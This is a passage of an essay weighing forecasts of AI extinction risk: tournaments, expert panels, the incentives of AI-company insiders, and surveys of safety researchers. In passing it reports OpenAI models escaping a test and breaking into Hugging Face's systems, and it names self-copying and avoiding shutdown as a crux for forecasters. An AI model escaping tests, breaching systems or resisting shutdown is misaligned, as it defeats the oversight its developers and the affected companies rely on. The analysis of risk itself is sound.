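Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters did not converge, although the organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would bring them together. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others. At the end, the experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was still eight times the superforecasters'.

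If two reasonable people pool everything they know, their estimates ought to move closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would never be embarrassed by being proved wrong. In support, they report that participants who strongly believed in AI risk gave especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. These participants also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

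That pattern is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. A person could sincerely believe that AI will be harmless for ten years and deadly after thirty, and would then give extreme answers only about the later date. Misjudging what others think is better evidence of bias, because the others' answers are known, but people who make that mistake aren't necessarily wrong about AI.

The format may also have discouraged persuasion. Participants who commented on the announcement described hastily written notes, replies that took more than a week, and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left fewer experts to argue with.

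Superforecasters did better than the experts at reciprocal scoring, and within both groups the people with higher scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top-scoring fifth of the AI experts, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole, but that fifth was only five people. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from being better at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

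### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive debate in April and May 2023, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The eleven concerned participants were all subject experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism.

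The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking, including on video calls. An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

| Group | Median hours spent | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% |

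Nearly all the change in estimates came from the concerned side, and argument was not the main reason for it. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Severin Field's survey suggested that people may doubt the risk because they don't know the arguments for it. These sceptics did know them. They put in a median of 80 hours, and afterwards each group could summarise the other's case well, yet the sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Field's explanation may still hold for engineers who have never encountered the arguments. The institute also chose people who disagreed strongly, and they are probably harder to persuade than most.

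The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. Most of these questions would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations, while the lack of one would reassure the concerned group. However, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

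This small effect makes sense, because the two sides would already disagree less if a single question were likely to settle the dispute. The groups also tended to need different evidence, with the concerned participants watching for progress in alignment research and the sceptics for lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if peers respond to new facts, but it can also keep a whole group from changing its view because everyone is waiting for someone else to change first.

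Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of AI outperforming people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by then at 90%, and the concerned group put it at 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to displace humanity as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. They also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

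This reflected different habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps, which the sceptics thought was a poor way to predict anything.

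The two sides' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and added outcomes such as a halving of the population or widespread misery, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. The sceptics didn't regard their own figures as reassuring either. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Who did better once the answers came in

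By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how accurate the forecasts were, including those for four AI results that came sooner than most participants expected. Three are language models' scores on the tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

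| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts may have understood AI better, but they did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts' error was larger. The experts seem to have expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both areas, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

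Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Before the scores came in, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) had preferred the superforecasters' estimates of biological catastrophe to the experts', partly on the basis of what it called "scant evidence" that superforecasters have the better record. The tournament, which compared the two groups directly, did not add to that evidence.

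Both groups clearly beat educated members of the public, but the typical individual failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts did better than most individuals. The rules had an advantage, since many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, someone who can't beat a simple extrapolation of current trends has not shown the kind of skill that would justify trusting their forecasts about 2100.

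The institute also checked whether more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the tournament provides no evidence that the best forecasters are more or less worried than the others.

However, this check was weak. Most of the 38 questions were not about AI, and participants who disagreed strongly about the long-term danger had largely agreed about the short term. Where their predictions for 2024 matched, the outcome can't show who is right about 2100.

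### Todd's review of AI forecasts

The four AI results were part of a wider pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks a good rule of thumb would have been to assume that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to eighteen months.

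Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the institute began in June 2025 and in which Benjamin Todd takes part. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents the survey's first results, including the FrontierMath forecast below. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days.

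| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software tasks AI can do with 80% success, by human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
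| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from the December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, whose results the organisation has now posted. Todd himself gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

Todd chose these measures after seeing the results. He had also argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, which gave him a reason to notice forecasts that were too slow. He does include his own wrong forecasts, which were also too slow, and the results are stark enough that choosing different measures would be unlikely to reverse them.

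But the rows should not count as four separate failures. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent speed-up in AI would last, and that he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and a forecaster who misjudged that alone would have been too low on nearly every test of AI.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. People underestimated what AI systems could do, but not how much those systems would change the world in the same period.

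When the institute asked LEAP members again about AI's overall impact in April and May 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected a larger impact than they had nine months earlier, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*.

### How the institute chose its panel

LEAP is the best current source on expert forecasts of AI catastrophe, and its members are a broader group than the tournament's volunteers. Murphy and colleagues looked for the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. Their lists included highly cited computer scientists, authors of top-rated conference papers, leading economists, staff at well-funded AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. They also added people from TIME's lists of the most influential people in AI and invited participants to recommend others.

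The panel has 339 experts. The breakdown by list covers 280 people who had completed at least one survey.

| Group | On the list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

Only 7% of the people on the lists took part, about half the response rate of the AI Impacts survey. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers so that participants match the original lists on known characteristics, and report that this doesn't change the main results. As with AI Impacts, weighting can't correct for differences of opinion between people who joined and similar people who didn't. The sample is weakest for industry, as only 20 of the 76 members who now work there are at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

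The institute gets a low response but more careful answers. It shows panellists past data, ties part of their pay to accuracy and asks for written reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each early survey, about three times as long as the AI Impacts questionnaire took, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

The institute found few differences between the four expert groups. In its first three rounds, it made 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, and 32 were statistically significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. This goes against the common belief that economists expect much less from AI than company staff do. But with groups of this size, the comparisons can detect only fairly large differences, and the questions were about progress and adoption, so the result doesn't show that industry staff and academics agree about catastrophe.

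### A share of votes, not a probability

The mistake in the first LEAP results went beyond confusing the closest of three scenarios with one that comes true, and it matters for anyone who wants to turn the later results into an overall risk. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would most closely match their "rapid" scenario, and a 28% chance for "slow". But the institute had asked panellists to predict what *percentage of the panel* would pick each scenario as the closest match in December 2030, not to give a probability.

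For example, someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panellist who expected 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid" would have answered 23% for it, even if they were certain that "moderate" would be the most popular choice. In November 2025 the institute changed its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

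### What the panel expected in mid-2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophe in LEAP's ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses the same threshold for catastrophe as the tournament and gives the median expert's probability that AI directly causes one under two of the scenarios for progress by 2030.

| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
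|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Both columns are conditional forecasts, so neither is the panel's estimate of the overall risk. To calculate that, a reader would need the panel's probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress, and can't get them from the first wave's 23% and 28%.

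The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the same outcome at 12% without assuming rapid progress. The LEAP median is lower even under that assumption. Opinion may have changed, but the two groups were also recruited very differently. The tournament's AI experts had volunteered to spend months on existential risk. The institute found most of LEAP's experts through their citations or employers, and the panel includes economists and policy researchers.

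Forecasts for smaller disasters were much higher. The institute asked for the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Panellists most often expected cyberattacks or faults that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A journalist could report this as "AI disaster more likely than not", although a tenth of humanity is about 16 million times as many people as 50.

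Here the superforecasters were more worried than the experts, although in the tournament they had given much lower figures for extinction and catastrophe. So they don't rate every danger from AI lower than the experts do. They seem to doubt that a serious accident would escalate to the deaths of hundreds of millions. Some panellists argued this in their written reasons, expecting early disasters to bring in protective rules before anything reached that scale.

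### Does underestimating progress mean underestimating risk?

Faster progress should raise a forecaster's estimate of risk if the estimate was low because they thought dangerous AI was unlikely to arrive in time. This was clearly part of the reason for the low estimates of the tournament's superforecasters. Those who replied to a follow-up survey gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When the organisers told them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the median rose to 1%.

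For any one person,

P(extinction from AI) ≥ P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction from AI, given AGI by 2070)

so someone with exactly those two views could give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 0.225 ÷ 1, or about 22%. (Medians come from different people, so this is only a rough guide to the group. The follow-up also didn't spell out that AI had to be the cause.) After the progress of the past two years, 22% looks very hard to defend. By their own reasoning, then, the superforecasters should now give something closer to 1%, over four times their earlier figure.

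The same correction would raise the experts' median from 2% to 6%, so the groups would still be far apart, and the 2023 debate shows why. The sceptics in it already thought it 90% likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant work by 2100, yet they put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.12%. Their main objections are about what goals such an AI would have, how hard people are to kill and how society would respond, so learning that AI is improving faster than expected doesn't address them.

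It should still lower their confidence somewhat. They expected AI to take about four centuries to displace humanity as the main force in the world, largely because they assumed that the world changes slowly. Rapid progress in AI is some evidence against that assumption, though the lack of any large effect on the economy so far is evidence for it.

LEAP panellists who expected faster progress to be more dangerous mostly said that it would give governments and companies less time to adapt. Suppose someone accepts the panel's figures for 2100 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, considers only the slow and rapid scenarios. If they thought rapid progress 20% likely, their overall estimate would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If recent results convinced them that it was 60% likely, their estimate would rise to 6.8%. Correcting a large error about the speed of AI would therefore not quite double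 their estimate of the risk.

The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, that would be a good reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of AI progress, but the sceptics' 0.12% estimate did not depend on AGI being far away.

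## Allowing for money and employment in AI companies

The leaders of AI companies came closer than superforecasters to predicting how fast AI would improve. They stand to make a great deal of money from AI, as do many of the employees who now warn that it could kill everyone. Critics on both sides think this money distorts what insiders say about the danger, but they disagree about whether it leads insiders to overstate or understate it.

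### Two theories of self-interest

One theory is that insiders exaggerate the risk, because an executive who warns that a product might end the world is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. LeCun meant this when he spoke of a "vested interest". Axios reported that when Evan Hubinger wrote in September that AI could kill all humans, many people took the post for "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion.

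Another version of this theory is that public alarm might lead to regulation that protects large companies from competition, because they can afford safety tests and licences that a start-up can't. The investor Marc Andreessen argued this in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared AI executives who ask for regulation to the bootleggers who got rich after religious campaigners won a ban on alcohol.

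The opposite theory is that insiders play the danger down. Part of their pay comes in shares, which would lose value if a government stopped their employer from building better models. Each company also fears falling behind if it slows down alone. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, holds this view. In a post reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

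Some past events fit this theory. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 specifically so that he could speak freely about the risk. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been telling departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the condition.

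The two theories lead us to expect different things:

| Evidence | If insiders exaggerate | If insiders play danger down |
|---|---|---|
| Private and anonymous remarks | Calmer than public ones | More worried than public ones |
| People who leave and give up their stake | Grow calmer | Grow more outspoken |
| Remarks about products now on sale | Stress how dangerous they are | Stress how safe they are |
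| Political spending | For rules that hurt smaller rivals | Against most rules |

Each theory could be right about different people, or about the same person on different subjects. A chief executive might oversell what next year's model will do while an engineer at the same company keeps quiet about bad test results. Insiders may also mostly be saying what they think.

### What 1,171 employees signed

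On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI improving faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

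The website lists 1,171 signatories, though *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave a slightly higher count. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, also signed, although Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

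Like the 2023 statement, the new one gives no probability, so readers can tell little from a signature about how high someone thinks the risk is. The new statement doesn't mention extinction or commit anyone to slowing down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause" but want the option of one later.

Signing also carried no obvious risk for junior employees, at least at Anthropic, where the chief executive and several co-founders had signed. And the claim that these companies may soon automate their own research would also work as marketing.

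The statement would be odd as a campaign for favourable rules, though, because limits on the pace of frontier AI development would fall mainly on the leading companies, which employ the signatories. Those companies might still gain if a slowdown kept every company in its current position, and a slowdown that binds all of them would hurt each one less than slowing down alone.

In the two months before the statement, the signatories had also seen export controls force Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and then seen officials make OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of its capabilities. A company that advertises by sounding dangerous can lose sales to such restrictions, which is a reason to doubt the simplest form of the marketing theory. The signatories also had a recent and unflattering reason for concern, because OpenAI's models had escaped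 a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems before the statement.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned on 8 September, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and staff there have to stay for six before they own their shares. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

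That is true of Anthropic. But he still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and those shares would rise if frightening talk raises the value of AI companies in general. Profit seems an unlikely motive for someone who had just accused OpenAI of endangering everyone's life, but a reader applying the test evenly should know about the shares.

He also gained an enormous audience, with more than 150 million views of his post within two days (Forlini, 2026). He can't have counted on that many. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February, his post warning that "the world is in peril" got about 1 million views in 48 hours. Jan Leike's complaint about safety on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg compares these figures and attributes much of the difference to timing, since most Americans had turned against new data centres by September.

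Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it would come under pressure to do so later. This counts in favour of his honesty, because someone who wanted to make the most dramatic case would probably have left it out. His warning is therefore a forecast, which outsiders can examine, and not a report of hidden wrongdoing.

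Others have left over similar concerns, including Alex Turner, who quit Google DeepMind in June, according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*. These departures fit the theory that employment keeps people quiet, but we hear mostly from leavers with something alarming to say. Researchers who leave because they think the danger is overblown are less likely to post about it, and much less likely to be read. Leavers may also keep a stake in the industry. Leike, for example, went on to work for Anthropic and signed the July statement while there.

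### The colleagues who stayed

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Hubinger's figure of over 10% within a decade was a personal estimate, not a company forecast. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to get one. It is hard to see how this helps to sell shares, since an advertiser would want the public to think both that the technology is dangerous and that Anthropic knows how to handle it.

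Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes a clarification in which Hubinger called the risk from present models low. Hubinger was worried about superintelligence that emerges once AI systems improve themselves. This view may be correct, but it is also convenient for an Anthropic employee because it places the danger in future systems rather than in the products the company sells now.

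Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually hold the most shares, so if money made people play the danger down, they should be the least concerned. Marks's remark therefore counts somewhat against that theory. It doesn't establish that money makes people exaggerate the danger, because senior staff may also know more about unreleased models, and many of those at Anthropic joined because they were already worried.

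Coxon's account of what the same kind of people say in private would be better evidence if others could confirm it. People who exaggerate for money have no reason to sound more frightened when no customer is listening. Axios' reporters say they have talked with dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them "increasingly spooked". But a conversation with a reporter isn't private in this sense, because customers may read what was said even if the reporter leaves out the speaker's name.

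In the week after Coxon's post, the heads of several frontier companies also called for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Executives risk little by calling for a slowdown if nobody expects one to happen. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown because it would help China, and that Beijing called the proposals "fearmongering". In the same article, John Strand, who owns a computer security company, said he had been leaning towards thinking the calls were "purely performative".

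Amodei's one promise that doesn't depend on anyone else is that Anthropic will give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. If the company keeps it, that will be better evidence of sincere concern than his essay in favour of slowing down.

In October Yoshua Bengio urged people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. If many of them do, later surveys of company staff will be harder to interpret. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers are seriously worried and 20 of them resign. The worried share falls from 40% to 25% without anyone changing their mind.

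### Company scientists who are less alarmed, and money against regulation

Not everyone who works on safety at a frontier company expects disaster. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but not the default outcome, according to PulseAugur's short summary of an interview, *Google DeepMind AGI safety head doubts catastrophic AI risk by default*. Shah's reason is that today's training is more likely to produce systems that pursue short-term rewards than systems with the ambitious long-term goals needed to take over the world.

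Shah has incentives both to understate and to overstate the risk. Google would presumably prefer the public to be calm, but a safety team is easier to fund if its managers think catastrophe is likely. So it isn't obvious how to discount Shah's opinion, and it's better to look at the argument.

LeCun has dismissed the risk both while at Meta and while at AMI Labs, so his Meta salary is unlikely to explain his opinion. But his present company depends on the idea that the leading approach to AI is a dead end, so it would be awkward for him to say that this approach could kill everyone.

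Investors have funded scepticism on a larger scale. Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* reported that Silicon Valley executives and investors were committing more than $100 million to a super PAC, a US campaign group that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Its first backers included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Center for AI Safety campaigns on the other side, but the donors announced the sum themselves. Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, so his firm's backing is consistent with his stated beliefs.

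So many of the AI industry's richest members are spending this much to prevent regulation that it would be odd if the industry as a whole were exaggerating the danger to obtain it. The theory fits Anthropic better, since it gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that campaigns for AI rules. The companies want different things. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, another open letter published in the same month as the July statement argued for the importance of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Strict controls on frontier models would be a nuisance to anyone who gives such models away.

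Spending against regulation shows that a lot of money depends on the public not being too worried about AI, though it doesn't show that the donors are hiding fears of their own. A reader who is suspicious of Anthropic's warnings should be as suspicious of reassurance from investors.

### How employees compare with outsiders

Anonymous surveys are useful here because respondents can't please an employer or impress an investor with their answers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the risk was the same for industry researchers as for academics. If money had changed people's real beliefs, and not only what they say in public, we would expect the two groups to differ under either theory. But "industry" in that survey covers far more than the few frontier companies.

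In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues did find that researchers in firms agreed more often than others that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. This fits the theory that employment makes people play down risks. But the statement was about AI risks in general, and someone could agree with it because they think the public worries about the wrong things.

Company researchers in that survey were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry about AI (7%, compared with 4% elsewhere). People who exaggerate the power of their products would be unlikely to complain about hype. Similar shares in each sector agreed that most people do not understand the potential risks, so company researchers weren't simply less worried about everything.

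*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with the 25 researchers who agreed, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mostly because it would speed up all the others.

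Every participant from a frontier company took the scenario seriously and reported regular discussions of it at work, while academics were more sceptical that AI would improve explosively. The participants who expressed little concern were largely academics. But only five participants did not name automated research as a top risk, so at least four of the nine academics did.

With groups this small, one person can change whether the difference looks real. If all five of those people were academics and none worked at a frontier company, chance would produce such a split about 3% of the time. If four were academics and one worked at a company, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. Field and colleagues also had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sort participants into categories for their charts. That is an odd choice for a study that compares AI companies with their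 critics, though there is no sign that it affected the results.

The four former employees are the most interesting group, because they know the companies from inside and no longer draw a salary there. Current employees mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while former employees had mixed views. This hints at a link between employment and optimism about the technology, but people may also leave because they have stopped believing in that path, or lose confidence in it after leaving because they can't see the latest results.

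One participant, a researcher who had left a frontier company, said the difference arose because people inside such companies had watched sceptical predictions fail one after another. Some of the more sceptical participants replied that companies answer to investors and so have a reason to promise too much.

Academics have incentives too. A doctoral student said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described scepticism as "a cultural thing in academia". A company researcher thought that academics could lose funding by talking about an intelligence explosion. Academics and company employees face different pressures, so academics can't serve as a neutral standard for measuring the companies' bias.

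Anthropic reported in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. The question was about ability, not danger, so the gap can't show that staff exaggerate the risk. It could reflect enthusiasm for the company's own product or knowledge of where the research is heading. The public has badly underestimated AI progress so far, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole gap to enthusiasm.

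### How much to discount a warning

A reader can allow for a speaker's interests with a short calculation. It starts with the odds that the speaker sincerely believes the risk is high, and updates them:

odds after the warning = odds before × [P(warning, if the speaker believes it) ÷ P(warning, if not)]

Suppose an employee is equally likely to believe or not believe that the risk is high. If 60% of believers would sign a joint statement, and 40% of the others would sign to please their colleagues or promote the company, a believer is 1.5 times as likely to sign. A signature therefore moves the odds that the employee is a believer from even to 1.5 to 1, raising the probability from 50% to 60%.

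Now suppose that an employee resigns, gives up valuable shares and publicly attacks the company. Perhaps 5% of believers would do this, and 0.5% of non-believers, who might want attention or have a grudge. Believers are then ten times as likely to do it, so the probability that the employee is a believer rises to 10/11, or 91%. For Coxon the ratio might be lower, because he kept his OpenAI shares. If it were 5, the probability would be 83%.

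Staying in the job is only weak evidence that an insider doesn't believe what they say, though people often ask why believers don't quit. On the same numbers, 95% of believers stay, as do 99.5% of non-believers, so staying lowers the probability that someone is sincere only from 50% to 49%. Very few people give up a well-paid job on principle, and some believe they can do more good from inside, so it's unfair to treat Hubinger's continued employment as proof of bad faith.

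All this evidence is about sincerity, and sincere people can be wrong. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain, perhaps in complete honesty, that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

A sincere warning can still be wrong, so a reader also has to judge how well insiders can tell whether the risk is high. Suppose that the risk is equally likely to be high or low, and that 60% of insiders would believe it is high if it were high, compared with 40% if it were low. The table shows how much evidence each kind of warning would then provide.

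| What the speaker does | Chance the speaker believes the risk is high | Chance the risk really is high |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| Gives a cheap warning | 60% | 52% |
| Gives a costly warning | 91% | 58% |
| Proves sincerity beyond doubt | 100% | 60% |

In this example, Coxon's sacrifice could raise a reader's estimate from 52% to 58%, but no sacrifice could raise anyone's estimate above 60%. Only better evidence that insiders judge the risk well could raise it further.

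More warnings would also help, but only if they were independent, as with Goldman's two experts who agree. Four sincere insiders would raise the 60% to about 84% if each had reached the same view separately, but would leave it at 60% if they had relied on the same evidence and arguments.

The warnings of September 2026 were far from independent. Hubinger and Marks were Coxon's colleagues and posted in reply to him. Paul Christiano, whom Chivers presented as a pioneer backing Coxon's warning, wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016. Two of their co-authors, Chris Olah and John Schulman, signed the July statement, as Amodei did. These people have discussed the same ideas with each other for a decade. They have probably found mistakes in each other's arguments, so their agreement is stronger evidence than one person's opinion, but much weaker than the same number of independent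 opinions.

Public attention can add to the illusion. Lichtenberg describes information cascades, in which people set aside their own judgement and take a side because so many others already have. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 150 million views are not evidence for or against the risk.

### Four questions for any source

When someone gives an opinion on the risk, it helps to know who employs them, which companies they hold shares in, who funds their work and what they would lose by saying the opposite. Their employer is usually clear from their job title. Shareholdings are harder to find out, since people who have left a company often keep its shares, as Coxon did with OpenAI's. Funding matters most for academics and non-profit staff, some of whom depend on donors with strong views about AI.

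The last question often turns up interests that the others miss:

| Speaker | Employer or stake | What saying the opposite would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | OpenAI shares; no Anthropic shares | Nothing when he resigned, as silence would have kept his job; now his public reputation |
| Hubinger | Anthropic | The case for the team that Hubinger leads |
| LeCun | AMI Labs | Part of the case for AMI Labs' alternative approach |
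| A sceptical professor | A university, perhaps with research grants | Possibly the respect of colleagues |

Everyone in the table has something to lose by changing sides, but only Coxon gave up money to take his. If a source won't say whether they own shares in an AI company, it is reasonable to assume that they do and to give their opinion less weight, whether it is alarming or reassuring.

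## Allowing for how AI safety specialists and their critics are selected

In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their median answer was 25% and their mean was 34%. When the AI Impacts survey asked AI researchers a similar question, the median answer was 5%. Few people get invited to such a summit unless they already think the risk is serious. This selection alone could produce much of the gap, even if nobody there knew more than other researchers or had more to gain.

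The two questions weren't identical. The summit question didn't specify a cause, so a nuclear war could count, and one respondent said most of their estimate came from indirect effects of that kind. The attendees' answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

### Earlier surveys of safety specialists

Such groups were already giving high figures in 2021. In May that year, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, university research centres and the funder Open Philanthropy, among other places. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was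 30% and the mean about 40%.

The answers varied widely by employer. The median was 70% among the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI and 26% among those at OpenAI.

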